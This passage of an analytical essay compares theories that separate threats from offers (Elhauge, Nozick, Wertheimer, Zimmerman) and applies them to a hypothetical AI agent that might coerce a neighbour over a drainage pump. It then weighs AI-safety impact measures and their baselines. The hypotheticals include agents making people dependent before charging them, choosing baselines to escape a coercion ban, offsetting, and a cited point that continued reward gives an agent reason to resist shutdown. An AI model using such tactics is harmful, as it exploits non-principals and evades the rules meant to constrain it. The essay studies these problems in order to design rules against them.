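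The Court struck down the threat to withdraw existing Medicaid funding. Chief Justice Roberts, in an opinion that two other justices joined, agreed with the states that the threat's only purpose was to make unwilling states join the expansion. Elhauge infers that Congress liked the expanded programme best, the existing programme second and no Medicaid least, so it would have kept paying if it could not attach the condition. Roberts wrote that practical constraints would "plainly inhibit, if not preclude" repeal of the existing programme. Elhauge notes that Congress grew more conservative after the ruling but made no move to abolish Medicaid.

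The Court allowed Congress to withhold the new money from states that refused to expand. Congress would have provided that money only to pay for the expansion, so a state that turned it down was no worse off than if Congress had made no proposal. The same statute therefore contained both a contrived threat and an ordinary offer.

Justice Ginsburg objected that Congress had the right to end Medicaid. Elhauge replies that whether a state loses something by refusing depends on what Congress would otherwise have done, not on what it could lawfully have done. This matters for AI agents because most of their threats would probably concern lawful acts. A is free to switch off its principal's pump on any day, but its demand on Ben can still be a threat.

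The government argued that the expansion was so generous that the states would be better off for having given in. Nozick argued similarly about private threats, treating a proposal as an offer if the recipient would prefer the whole package to the predicted course of events. Elhauge answers that nobody needs to threaten people who like the terms. A year after the Court removed the threat, fourteen states had rejected the expansion. They may have been foolish, but their constitutional right was to decide for themselves. The same answer applies to an agent that claims to be threatening Ben for his own good.

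The ruling also has a rough counterpart to the margin m. Roberts found that losing Medicaid money would cost a state more than 10 per cent of its budget and leave it with no real option. He contrasted this with a 1987 case in which the Court had let Congress withhold highway money from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. That money was less than half of one per cent of the state's budget.

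All this fits Elhauge's test well, but it fits others too. Roberts wrote about the purpose of the threat, and Mitchell Berman, who thinks courts should ask about purpose, reached a similar conclusion about the case. The Court admitted that it could not say where the line lies. Elhauge's test is therefore a plausible reconstruction of the decision, not a rule the justices announced.

Bayern (2015), in *The Limitations of Economic Reasoning in Analyzing Duress*, doubts that any simple formula of this kind can work. He was answering Mark Seidenfeld and Murat Mungan, who had tried to reduce duress to attempts to redistribute wealth instead of producing it, but his doubt would extend naturally to Elhauge's single factual question. Huberfeld and Lawrence, in *The Missing Constitutional Law of Executive Conditions* (2026), report that courts still struggle to identify when pressure turns into compulsion.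 They describe a wave of lawsuits over conditions that the second Trump administration imposed without new legislation, for example on universities and law firms. They propose closer scrutiny of conditions that officials impose without using lawmaking power delegated by Congress, so their remedy depends on who made the proposal as well as on its effect.

### History, equality and prediction

The Medicaid ruling cannot show that prediction is the right baseline, because a baseline based on the past gives the same results. States had been receiving the existing money and had never received the new money. The legal scholar Seth Kreimer, building on Nozick, proposed in 1984 that courts use three baselines together. As Elhauge describes them, history is what the government has given this person before, equality is what it gives other people, and prediction is what it would have given without the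 condition.

While Ben's pump costs 5 to run, A's demand may count as a threat under all three baselines, because Ben has had free drainage for years, A drains other neighbours' fields without charge, and A would have gone on draining his. If the cost rises to 30 and the other pumps stay cheap, the demand is still a threat under the baselines of history and equality, but not under predicted conduct. If a rule forbids the demand on grounds of history or equality, Ben gets no drainage at all.

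The historical baseline can also make the opposite mistake when a benefit is new. Suppose A builds another pump because it will pay for itself, and running it will also drain a field that has always been wet. Because the field has never been drained before, the historical baseline permits A to demand money from its owner for switching the pump on. Under the predictive baseline, the demand is a threat, because A would have run the pump anyway.

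Kreimer defended history as a baseline because people come to rely on what they have been given. Elhauge answers that nobody has yet relied on a new benefit, and that if an old benefit was going to end, a ban on bargaining over it leaves the people who relied on it worse off. He uses history and equality only as evidence of what the government would otherwise have done. A government that has paid for years would probably have continued, and one that pays everybody else probably has a reason to pay that also applies to the person who refuses its condition.

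*King v Burwell*, a 2015 Supreme Court case, could have tested the difference. The challengers interpreted the Affordable Care Act as denying tax credits in any state that did not set up its own insurance exchange. The credits were new, so no state had a history of receiving them. Elhauge argues that the threat to withhold them would still have been contrived, because a Congress aiming at universal insurance would have given the credits unconditionally if it had to choose. The Court held that the Act contained no such threat, so it did not have to decide the question.

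Simons (1989), in *Offers, Threats, and Unconstitutional Conditions*, comes close to the same baseline. He defines a threat as a government proposal to make a citizen worse off than she would otherwise be unless she accepts an objectionable condition. According to Elhauge, though, Simons stops using predicted conduct as the baseline when the condition is plausibly relevant to the programme's purposes. Elhauge objects that a condition can be relevant without being important enough for the government to withhold the benefit over it.

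### Does the argument need a contract?

The fishermen had a contract that fixed what each side owed before anyone made a demand. A and Ben have none, and most strangers an AI agent deals with will have no contract with it either. It therefore matters how much of Elhauge's argument still holds without a contract.

He does extend it. In the constitutional cases, he says, the Constitution sets the relevant entitlements, and his proof needs neither a contract nor a record of past benefits. For new private contracts, he usually looks to the market price. But some source of entitlements still matters to him, since he accepts that Congress may use contrived threats to discourage conduct that no constitutional right protects. So even on his account, showing that a penalty is wrong requires a right, in addition to the prediction that shows it is a penalty.

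The case for allowing warnings applies equally to Ben, because it depends only on how each side ranks the outcomes. Forbidding a contrived threat still leaves Ben better off, but it no longer follows that A's principal gains from the ban. The fishermen could expect a better wage in return for giving up their power to make threats, whereas Ben never agreed a price for drainage that could rise in return for A's restraint. When the pump costs 5, A's principal loses 30 from the ban and gets nothing in return.

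A general ban might still be mutually beneficial across the whole society, because everyone who has an agent is also a non-principal to everyone else's agents. Elhauge mentions that a person who can make contrived threats may receive them too. Somebody with one pump and one field might well come out ahead under the ban, but the owner of every pump in the valley would not, so restricting that owner has to be justified by the protection of others.

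Someone must then explain why Ben deserves protection from losing drainage that nobody owed him. Sullivan raised this objection in *Unconstitutional Conditions and the Distribution of Liberty* in 1989, long before Elhauge wrote, arguing that nobody can distinguish a threat from an offer without "some notion of why the offeree is entitled to expect better". Since the government rarely owes anyone a particular benefit, she concluded that cases about conditions on benefits have no baseline.

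Elhauge answers half of this well. What a government would have done provides a baseline even for a benefit it was free to withhold, but that doesn't by itself explain why doing worse than the baseline wrongs anybody. The pump case has a modest explanation that doesn't depend on drainage rights. If A stops a profitable pump, its principal loses 15 and Ben loses 60, and A's only reason is to make this demand or later ones more effective. People who disagree about whether Ben has a right to drainage could still agree that agents should not raise money this way. That doesn't settle whether they would also excuse harms that an agent would have caused without any such reason.

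### Would it be better to enforce deals made under credible threats?

Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2004), in *The Law of Duress and the Economics of Credible Threats*, share Elhauge's concern that a rule against coercion may hurt the people it should protect, but they propose a different test. They argue that whether courts enforce an agreement made under a threat to refrain from dealing should depend solely on whether the threat was credible. They reason that if courts won't enforce Ben's promise to pay, the promise is useless to A, who will stop the pump. They conclude that the doctrine of duress makes performance less likely, because it prevents the threatened party from making the commitment needed for a deal.

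Suppose the pump costs 5, and A's developers have trained it never to say anything false, so once it has threatened to stop the pump unless Ben pays, it will carry out the threat. The threat is contrived but credible, so courts should enforce Ben's promise under the credibility test but not under Elhauge's. Once A has made the threat, an enforceable promise is better for Ben because it leaves him with 70 instead of 40. Before A makes the threat, Ben is better off if A knows that courts won't enforce his promise, because A then has no reason to threaten him and he keeps 100. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar take the threat as given, while Elhauge wants the law to stop people from making it.

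In *Credible Coercion* (2004), Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar accept that legal relief can help the coerced party if the stronger party would not have carried out its threat, or if the law can discourage people from making threats. This narrows the disagreement considerably, and much of what remains is about whether deterrence works.

Elhauge also argues that the credibility test is circular. Suppose A gains from stopping Ben's pump only because other neighbours will hear of it and promise to pay. Those promises are worth something to A only if courts will enforce them. If courts do, A's threat is credible, and enforcement is right under the test. If courts don't, the threat is not credible, and refusing to enforce is also right under the test. Elhauge's own test avoids this problem because its no-threat world contains no reputations for carrying out threats. He adds that Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar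 acknowledge the difficulty and make an exception when a proposer has taken special steps to make its threat credible. His test needs no exception for such steps, provided the proposer would not have taken them without the prospect of a threat.

Deterrence seems more promising for AI agents than for fishermen. A developer can train an agent not to make contrived threats, whereas the fishermen were deterred only by the chance that a court would rule against them after the season. But some agents will break the rule, and Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar warn in *Credible Coercion* that giving the weaker party relief afterwards leads the stronger party to carry out its threat. If Ben could reclaim his 30 next week, A would have little reason to keep the pump on today.

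A ban could instead fine A's principal for the demand itself, whether or not Ben pays. Once A has made the demand, the fine is the same whatever happens next, so it gives A no additional reason to stop the pump. But a fine large enough to outweigh the expected payment could still deter the demand. Elhauge's remedy is to void the agreement, which is natural in contract law but leaves the person who has just received the threat with more to deal with.

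### Deals that harm other people

The welfare argument for allowing warnings counts only the two parties to the deal, which in blackmail leaves out the public. Someone who has collected embarrassing information usually gains little by publishing it, and would not have collected it without the hope of payment. Elhauge classes this as a contrived threat. A ban saves the victim's money and the blackmailer's wasted effort, and the public learns no less than it would without the ban.

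An investigative reporter who offers to drop a story for a fee is different because she would otherwise have published it, so her proposal is only a warning. She and her subject may both prefer the deal, but her readers lose out. Elhauge says that when the story concerns a crime, the public's interest in knowing outweighs the two parties' interests, so courts should not enforce the agreement. He thinks the balance is less clear for information that is embarrassing but not criminal. People who settle lawsuits often pay for confidentiality too, and nobody treats them as blackmailers.

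Elhauge answers that the reporter's deal is objectionable because it harms third parties, not because it coerces anyone. This keeps harm to third parties out of the definition of a threat, but the predictive test then does not count some very bad proposals as threats. If A had proof that Ben had sold contaminated grain and was about to report him, it could offer to stay silent for 30. Ben would welcome the offer, and refusing it would leave him no worse off than if A had reported him without making it.

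The problem can also arise without secrets. Suppose that the water A pumps out of Ben's field floods Carla's meadow, costing her 70 a season. When the pump costs 30 to run, A's warning leads to a deal that keeps it running. Compared with stopping the pump, this leaves A's principal and Ben 50 better off in total and Carla 70 worse off. Like Ben, Carla is a non-principal, but a ban on coercion does not protect her because nobody has made her a proposal. Protecting her would require a separate rule about the harm an agent may cause to people outside a deal.

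## What if the predicted conduct is itself wrong?

A predictive baseline includes whatever the proposer was going to do anyway, however cruel. In Nozick's example, a slave owner beats a slave every day, regardless of how the slave behaves. One day he proposes to skip the beating if the slave does a disagreeable job. Refusing would leave the slave no worse off than predicted, so the proposal counts as an offer. Most people think it is a threat. If they are right, the predictive test has a serious defect, because someone who regularly harms others could demand things in return for stopping, and the test would not count this as a threat.

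The objection depends on these beatings having no purpose. Real slave owners often beat people to make them obey. On Elhauge's baseline, where nobody can communicate a threat, an owner would have no reason to give such a beating, so a proposal to skip one would count as a threat. The objection therefore applies only to harm done for its own sake or as a side effect of something else. AI agents may have little spite, but an agent that farms, trades or moves goods for its principal will often harm strangers as a side effect, and it may notice that they would pay it to stop.

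### The callous boatman and the drug supplier

Failing to help someone can raise the same problem, as with Nozick's boatman who wants payment for a rescue. *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), a course handout on Wertheimer, sets the price at 10,000 dollars. Suppose a child is drowning, and a boatman who would otherwise have rowed past asks her father for that much. Under the predictive test, he is making an offer. A kinder boatman, who would have rescued her for nothing but notices the father's expensive coat and asks for the same sum, is making a threat. There is a reason to classify the demands differently, since only the kinder man's deprives the father of a free rescue, but the classification doesn't show which man is worse.

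The baselines disagree in the opposite direction about Nozick's drug supplier, who demands that a regular customer beat somebody up to get his drugs. This is a threat on the predictive baseline but not on the moral one. Tretyakov (2018), in *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?*, adds a sequel in which the police have arrested the supplier and a new dealer makes the same demand. The customer no longer expects drugs from anyone, so the demand is now an offer. Tretyakov treats the fact that it is still immoral as a reason to consider a moral baseline. But a baseline based on the customer's rights also makes the demand an offer, because he has no right to the new dealer's drugs. The demand is immoral because of what the deal does to the person he beats up.

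*Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman, 1981) discusses a more respectable case, taken from the philosopher Daniel Lyons. A donor who has supported a college for years says he will stop unless it admits more women. Zimmerman thinks this is a coercive threat, even though the donor's demand may well be just. A purely moral baseline would not count it as a threat, because the donor owes the college nothing.

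### Nozick's preference rule

Where the baselines differ, Nozick uses the one that the recipient prefers, so both the slave owner and the usual drug supplier are making threats. If W_M is the recipient's expected welfare when the proposer behaves as it ought to, Nozick's rule changes the formula to:

shortfall = max(W₀, W_M) − W_R

Gorr thought that if preferences matter here, they should settle every case. The formula suggests an answer, because a recipient is worse off than the better of two baselines exactly when he is worse off than at least one. Nozick could therefore have left preferences out and required that refusal leave the recipient no worse off than he would otherwise have been, and no worse off than he ought to be. On this test, a customer's wish for free electricity is irrelevant because free electricity is neither predicted nor owed.

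Lyons proposed a test of roughly this kind. As Zimmerman quotes it, an offer is coercive if the recipient is rationally reluctant to give what is asked in exchange and knows either that he has a right to the good on easier terms or that the proposer would have supplied it on easier terms if there had been no chance to trade.

Adding a moral baseline can turn offers into threats but never the reverse, so its only effect, as Elhauge points out, is to forbid some proposals about harm that was coming anyway. He gives the example of breaking a contract, which some people think is always wrong. If they are right, Nozick's rule forbids any supplier to say that it will not deliver at the old price, even if it cannot afford to deliver, because customers always prefer delivery. Elhauge also complains that Nozick never explains what morality requires, so nobody can tell how many honest warnings the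 rule would forbid.

### Wertheimer's moral baseline

Wertheimer's solution is to use the moral baseline alone, so that the slave owner makes a threat and the drug supplier does not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wertheimer adds that a threat coerces only if it leaves the recipient no reasonable choice but to give in. Someone threatened with a beating might have no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, but might still have a reasonable choice to refuse to commit a murder.

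Garnett, in *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad*, explains the appeal of this approach with an example of two pharmacists. Each will hand over an urgently needed medicine only for 50 dollars. One runs a private business and charges a fair price. The other is a public employee who must dispense the medicine free and wants a kickback. Only the public employee seems to coerce the patient, apparently because her patient has a right to the medicine.

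The predictive test will usually distinguish these pharmacists too. If the public employee could not ask for a kickback, she would have no reason to keep the medicine, but the private pharmacist still would not give hers away. The test fails only if the public employee would have withheld the medicine anyway, perhaps because she was too lazy to fetch it. People generally break rules for some gain, and when that gain is the victim's payment, predicted conduct tends to match proper conduct.

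Moral baselines also give doubtful results in some cases. Garnett imagines someone who tells a devoted partner that their relationship will end unless the partner leaves a religious community. Nobody has a right to another person's continued love, so this is not a threat on a moral baseline, yet many people would call it coercive. On a predictive baseline, it is a threat if the relationship would otherwise have continued. Garnett thinks there are two concepts of coercion, one that picks out wrongs and another that picks out a way a life can go badly.

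### Zimmerman's island

Zimmerman wanted to explain the slave case without relying on rights. He reasoned that people who argue about whether capitalism coerces workers think they are arguing about freedom, and that if they first had to settle whether capitalism is just, a finding of coercion would add nothing. He also thought that a theory with two baselines would need two explanations of why coercion is wrong. This second concern matters less for a ban, because legislators can forbid things for more than one reason.

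He concedes that the slave owner makes a genuine offer, but argues that some offers are coercive. An offer is coercive when the recipient would strongly prefer a different starting position, that position is feasible, and the proposer actively prevents him from having it. The slave would much rather be free, and his owner prevents that, even if somebody else originally enslaved him.

Zimmerman's main example is an island with two factories, both offering far worse jobs than the mainland. One factory owner kidnaps a worker, abandons him on the beach, and returns the next day to propose a job as an alternative to starving. In a variant, the other owner finds the worker first and proposes the same terms. The worker would have starved if nobody had proposed a job, so both proposals are offers on a simple predictive baseline. Zimmerman thinks both owners exploit the worker but only the kidnapper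 coerces him. He therefore compares the kidnapper's proposal with what the worker would have had without the kidnapper's interference, which is a better job on the mainland.

If the kidnapper seized the worker in order to hire him cheaply, Elhauge's baseline should give the same result, because the kidnapping would not have happened without the prospect of making the demand. If he had some other motive and thought of the factory only afterwards, Zimmerman's remedy still covers the case but Elhauge's baseline does not. Zimmerman's remedy does not help the drowning child's father, though. Zimmerman would call the boatman's offer coercive if he had secretly removed the lifejacket beforehand, but not if he merely happened along.

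It is hard to say what counts as preventing someone from having a better position. An encyclopedia entry with the same title as Zimmerman's article, *Coercive Wage Offers*, describes Lawrence Alexander's 1983 objection. Capitalists could give all their capital to their workers, who would presumably prefer this. By keeping it, capitalists "prevent" the workers from having a better position, so nearly every wage offer would count as coercive. Similarly, Ben would be better off if A's principal gave him the pump.

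An editor put two cases to Zimmerman that raise a related difficulty. In one, someone steals a car that its owner needs for work and offers to return it if the owner does a disagreeable task. In the other, the person who needs the car had stolen it years earlier, and its rightful owner takes it back before making the same offer. Both proposers have removed the recipient from a position he strongly prefers. Zimmerman is unsure whether the rightful owner's offer is coercive, and says that if his theory is otherwise the best one, we may have to give up a few intuitions. But a rule for AI agents that treated repossessing a stolen car like stealing one would be hard to defend, and avoiding that result requires deciding who owns the car.

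The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the dispute about coercive offers may be mostly verbal, since any coercion seems to lie in the acts that keep the recipient from doing better. This helps with the island case. A rule should forbid the kidnapping and require the kidnapper to take the worker home, because forbidding only the job offer would leave him starving on the beach.

### Elhauge's reply

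Elhauge answers Nozick in much the same way, by extending his defence of warnings to wrongful acts. He argues that banning the warning does not prevent the wrongful act, and that if the law does not deter the act, the remedy is a heavier penalty for it. He adds that the law often has good reasons for not punishing immoral conduct more severely. Courts apply rules imprecisely, so heavier penalties would also deter useful acts. Some immoral conduct will therefore continue even under the best possible laws, and bargains can reduce the harm it does.

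The reply is correct about the slave's immediate interests, since he gets the beating if his owner may not propose to skip it. But the proposal can be coercive even if forbidding it would not help him. The preferred term for such proposals in the course handout *Coercion* is "immoral offers", which fits Elhauge's approach fairly well.

But "increase the penalty" is advice to a legislature, and the slave's legislature allows his owner to beat him. Elhauge confines his theory to threats of otherwise lawful acts because he considers threats of illegal acts easy to condemn. He can treat the line between threats and warnings as purely factual because he relies on the law to settle which acts are acceptable. When the law wrongly permits an act, his test therefore treats that act as acceptable too.

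### An agent that lawfully floods a meadow

An AI agent could cause a steady, lawful harm without malice. Suppose again that A's pump makes a profit of 15 a season and lawfully floods Carla's meadow, which costs her 70. A could prevent the flooding by digging a ditch for 10, but it has no reason to, because its principal would pay and Carla would benefit. A then tells Carla that it will dig the ditch if she pays 30.

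Under the predictive test, this proposal is an offer. If Carla accepts, she loses 30 instead of 70, and A's principal makes 35 instead of 15. If a rule forbids only the proposal, A keeps flooding the meadow and she loses 70. Carla could write to A first and offer to pay, but a rule that let A accept would encourage it to drop hints, and a rule that didn't would leave her meadow flooded.

Now suppose the law reliably enforces a ban on flooding a neighbour's land. A digs the ditch at its principal's expense, because doing so still leaves a profit of 5, which is better than switching the pump off, and Carla loses nothing. If A said it would flood her land unless she paid 30, refusing would leave her 70 worse off than she would be under A's predicted conduct, so the demand would be a threat. A reliable ban on the harm makes the predictive test give the same result as the moral baseline, and A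 does not have to form a view about Carla's rights.

This depends on enforcement. If the fine is 50 and A has a one in ten chance of having to pay it, flooding costs 5 on average and the ditch costs 10. An agent that cared only about profit would break the law, and its proposal to Carla would be an offer again. A rule could prevent this by setting the baseline as if the agent obeyed the law. Elhauge's argument seems to count against that approach, because forbidding A to sell relief from an illegal flood also makes the flood more likely. He does not take the argument that far, and there is a good reason not to, since an agent that could charge people for relief from its own offences would have more reason to commit them.

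His reply helps Carla much less if flooding stays lawful. She may pay A to dig the ditch, but A can ask for anything up to 70, and the test neither limits the price nor gives A a reason to dig unpaid. The drowning child's father is in a similar position if the law lets strangers withhold aid. There is no penalty to increase, and if the boatman's demand were forbidden, the boatman would row past. A legal duty to rescue would solve the problem. Without one, a price limit like the one in salvage law would at least protect the father's savings.

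### Three rules compared

The cases allow us to compare a purely predictive rule with two alternatives. One uses whichever baseline is better for the recipient, as Nozick did. The other keeps the predictive baseline but adds a list of acts that no agent may carry out, and assumes that agents obey the list.

| Proposal | Purely predictive | Better of the two baselines | Predictive with a list |
|---|---|---|---|
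| Slave owner will skip a daily beating in return for a job | offer | threat | threat, if the list bans beatings |
| Usual drug supplier adds a violent condition | threat | threat | threat, unless the list already bans the sale |
| Callous boatman asks for 10,000 | offer | threat, if he owes a rescue | offer, unless the list requires rescue |
| A asks Carla for 30 to stop flooding her | offer | threat, if she has a right to a dry meadow | threat, if the list bans flooding |

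Using the better baseline gives the most intuitive verdicts and has a practical advantage over pure prediction. A slave owner gains nothing by claiming that he would have beaten the slave anyway, because the moral baseline applies whether or not that is true. He also has no reason to keep beating the slave in order to sell exemptions.

The disadvantage is that the agent has to decide what it owes the recipient. If A concludes that Carla has no right to a dry meadow, which is the conclusion that suits its principal, the rule has no effect. If A concludes that she does, the rule bars its proposal but still lets it flood the meadow. Carla would be better off if the list banned flooding. A right clear enough to serve as a baseline is usually clear enough to go on the list, where it also protects people who never receive a proposal.

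Some duties are an exception. Many people think a stranger ought to rescue a drowning child but would hesitate to make a law requiring it. Using the better baseline here is the worst of the available rules for the child, because a boatman who may not charge for a rescue and does not have to help will row on. It may still seem an attractive compromise to these people, since it condemns the boatman's demand for payment without forcing him to help.

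The list with a predictive baseline is therefore the best of the three for AI agents. Legislators still have to make a moral decision about whether to include flooding, but they can argue about it once and in public instead of leaving each agent to settle it in its principal's favour. Lists will also have gaps, especially for harms that are new or that nobody can define without also covering useful conduct. In those gaps the rule works exactly like the purely predictive one, so if flooding isn't listed, Carla has to pay A or put up with the water.

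## Would it be better to compare with the agent doing nothing?

A predictive baseline makes Ben's protection depend on what A was going to do, which A knows better than anyone and may have reason to misreport. Comparing with A doing nothing avoids this dependence on A's plans, but "doing nothing" is hard to define, and a bad choice of baseline can lead an agent to do harm it would otherwise have avoided. AI safety researchers found both problems in their work on impact measures, which are penalties that discourage an AI system from changing the world more than its task requires.

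### How an impact measure works

Suppose a designer rewards a robot for carrying a box across a room. If a vase stands on the shortest path and the reward takes no account of vases, the robot has no reason to walk round it. Designers can't list everything a robot should leave alone, so an impact measure penalises change in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this total at each step:

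task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

Here d measures how far the world is from the baseline, and β sets how much that distance matters. An agent has to break eggs to make an omelette. With a suitable β, the penalty is small enough that the agent still makes the omelette, but large enough that it walks around a vase instead of breaking it to save a moment.

Researchers have mainly compared three baselines. The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing from the start. The stepwise inaction baseline keeps the agent's earlier actions and replaces only its latest one with doing nothing.

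In these experiments, "doing nothing" is a specific action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein had earlier proposed comparing with a world in which nobody ever turned the agent on. That can give a different result because an agent can influence its surroundings just by being present, as Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans note in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021).

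### Sushi, a vase and an open door

Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in grid worlds, which are small simulations made of squares. In the Sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, and the agent should leave the dish alone while walking to a goal. In the Vase world, a belt carries a vase towards a drop. The agent earns its reward by taking the vase off the belt and should then leave it off.

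| Baseline | Sushi world | Vase world |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | takes the dish off the belt under two of three types of measure | saves the vase |
| Inaction | leaves the dish alone | puts the vase back under five of eight variants |
| Stepwise inaction | leaves the dish alone | saves the vase |

With the starting-state baseline, the customer eating the dish counts as a change to the world, so the agent takes the dish away to prevent it, which is called interference. The exception was a measure based only on how hard it is to get back to the starting state. The agent could never get back, so its penalty was always at the maximum and it had no reason to touch the dish.

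The inaction baseline removes this problem because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so this baseline counts an intact vase as a deviation. The agent therefore takes the vase off the belt, collects its reward and puts the vase back to be smashed, which is called offsetting. This didn't happen under measures that ignore reversible changes, because they don't penalize taking the vase off the belt. The stepwise baseline penalizes each change only once, when the agent makes it, so the agent gains nothing by reversing the change later.

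Agents with no penalty scored 0.8 out of 1 in the Sushi world and 0.98 in the Vase world, so the penalties caused most of the bad behaviour. These worlds were designed to expose such faults, and the results don't measure how often the faults would arise elsewhere. But they do show that, depending on the baseline, a penalty meant as a precaution can give an agent a reason to break a vase.

The stepwise baseline did best in these tests, but two years later Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) recommended the inaction baseline instead, in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. They imagined an agent that opens the front door to go to the shops, on a day when the wind will knock over a vase if the door is left open. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the stepwise baseline already includes the breakage and the agent has no reason to go back and close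 the door. Researchers can add a forecast of delayed effects, but then the agent is penalised for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. The inaction baseline assumes the agent never opened the door, so the vase would still be standing and the agent has a reason to close the door.

Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both undo the agent's own effects, but saving the vase was the purpose of the task, whereas opening the door was only a means of getting to the shops. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using the inaction baseline and rewarding every state in which the task is complete, so that the agent loses reward if it undoes its work. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough for this may also make the agent ignore side effects, that some tasks have no point of completion, and that an agent that keeps receiving reward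 after it finishes has a reason to resist being shut down. They consider offsetting unsolved. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline, because it avoids penalising one action several times and gives inaction no penalty.

Both inaction baselines have problems when the agent is driving. A car on a winding road will crash if its driver does nothing, so Krakovna and colleagues note that the stepwise baseline gives no penalty to an agent that spills coffee in the car, since the coffee would spill in the crash anyway. The baseline in which the agent does nothing from the beginning has the same problem if the agent took over from a human when the car was already moving. Lindner and colleagues conclude that a baseline should represent a safe policy. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues argue that it should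 instead represent what happens by default, even if the result is bad, because the agent did not cause it. This resembles the disagreement between moral and predictive baselines for threats.

For a ban on coercion, the driving case is a much more serious problem than spilt coffee. Suppose an agent is driving a non-principal along a motorway and says it will let go of the wheel unless she pays 30. If she refuses, she will be no worse off than if the agent did nothing from that moment on, so the proposal counts as an offer on a stepwise inaction baseline.

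### What does "nothing" mean for a pump?

When A demands 30 to keep the pump running, Ben will have 40 if he refuses and A carries out its threat. Whether that is worse for him than A doing nothing depends on how the pump starts and stops, which should hardly matter. If A has to start the pump every morning, it stops if A does nothing. Ben's baseline is then 40, and every demand is an offer, even if A would certainly have gone on pumping. If the pump runs until someone switches it off, his baseline is 100, and every demand is a threat, even if A can't afford the electricity. An agent could therefore change whether its demand counts as a threat or an offer by fitting a different switch.

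One could avoid the switch by comparing Ben's situation with a world in which A had never existed. Suppose that in that world Ben would have dug a drain worth 80 a season to him. Refusing A's demand leaves him 40 worse off than he would have been there, so the demand is a threat by this comparison.

| Meaning of "A does nothing" | Ben's baseline | Shortfall if he refuses | Result with m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
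| A doesn't start the pump today | 40 | 0 | offer |
| A doesn't switch off a running pump | 100 | 60 | threat |
| A never existed, and Ben dug a drain | 80 | 40 | threat |
| A never existed, and Ben dug nothing | 40 | 0 | offer |

None of these results depends on whether A would have stopped the pump without being paid. That makes an inaction baseline attractive, but also unsuitable for separating threats from warnings. Suppose running the pump costs 30 and A is about to stop it. If Ben would have dug a drain in a world without A, the rule forbids A from offering to keep draining his field for 30. His field then goes undrained this season, because he never actually dug the drain.

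The starting-state baseline would do even more harm if it were part of A's objective. If Ben's field was wet when A began work and Ben later decided to drain it himself, A would have a reason to fill in his ditch. A ban on coercion that used this baseline wouldn't give A that reason, because the ban only classifies A's proposals and doesn't reward A for keeping fields wet. But it would still ignore every improvement Ben had made since A arrived. If Ben's own drain had raised the value of his season from 40 to 100, A could threaten to block the drain and the threat would be classified as an offer.

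### Making Ben dependent first

A patient agent can also exploit the stepwise baseline. Suppose A starts pumping for free because it expects that Ben will then never dig his drain. A few seasons later, it demands 30. The baseline now takes the missing drain as given, like the open door. Ben gets 40 if A does nothing today and 40 if he refuses to pay, so the baseline treats the demand as an offer, even though A made Ben dependent on it and is now charging him for relief from that dependence.

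Forecasting delayed effects would not help much. An impact measure could penalise A when it started pumping, if anyone foresaw that Ben would then give up on building a drain. But at that point A was giving Ben free drainage and had made no proposal to which a ban on coercion could apply. By the time A makes one, the penalty has already been applied, and A no longer has any reason to give up its advantage.

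A baseline that leaves A out from the start resists this tactic, because the drain Ben would have dug without A stays in the comparison however long A waits. (A predictive baseline can be vulnerable too, if A changes what it is predictably going to do.) But someone has to describe the world without A, which gets harder every year. After one season it may be reasonable to say that Ben would have dug a drain, but after twenty he might have sold the field, changed crops or gone into another business. Lindner and colleagues note that in environments where small changes have large effects, the world without the agent soon becomes fundamentally different from the real one.

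Even a perfect description of the world without A would become less relevant over time. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, warn that reversing changes from long ago may do severe harm, since other people may have relied on them in their decisions. Suppose someone buys the field from Ben after twenty years and pays extra because it is dry. Without A, the buyer might be living in another country, and it would be strange to decide whether A is threatening her by working out how much she would have earned there.

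Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise for impact measures, in which the agent compares whole plans over a limited period with doing nothing for that period. Within the period, the agent would have a reason to close the door it had opened, but no reason to reverse changes from decades ago. A ban on coercion could similarly compare A's conduct with doing nothing over the past one or two seasons. This would catch an agent unwilling to wait, but A could avoid it by pumping for free until the period had passed. How long A could wait would depend on how much it lost each free season. At a running cost of 5 it loses nothing, because the pump is profitable anyway.

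### A threat may have very little impact

These difficulties come partly from using impact measures for a purpose their designers didn't intend. An impact measure restrains an agent as it pursues its task. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes the baseline in this literature as a reference point for measuring impact and constraining behaviour. Applying a ban on coercion means judging a message from one party to another, and sending that message may change very little in the world.

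If A's threat works, Ben pays and the pump keeps running. The field is dry, as it would be if A had pumped in silence, and the only difference is that 30 has moved from Ben to A's principal. The large change comes only if Ben refuses and A stops the pump, and an agent that is good at choosing its victims will rarely have to carry out a threat. A penalty on impact could even favour threats over honest work such as digging a ditch, because the digging changes the physical world more than sending a threatening letter does.

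A large enough task reward can also outweigh the penalty, so the agent goes ahead. That is right when the agent has to break eggs to make an omelette, but a ban is meant to stop A from threatening Ben however much its principal would gain.

Many impact measures also protect the wrong party. The main measures that Krakovna and colleagues tested record what the agent could still do, such as which states it could reach or how well it could pursue other goals. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes this criticism of methods that preserve future tasks or attainable utility, and puts a constraint on harm to the recipient ahead of the agent's objective. In the pump case, A loses few options by leaving the pump off for a week, because it can switch it back on whenever it likes, but Ben could lose his crop.

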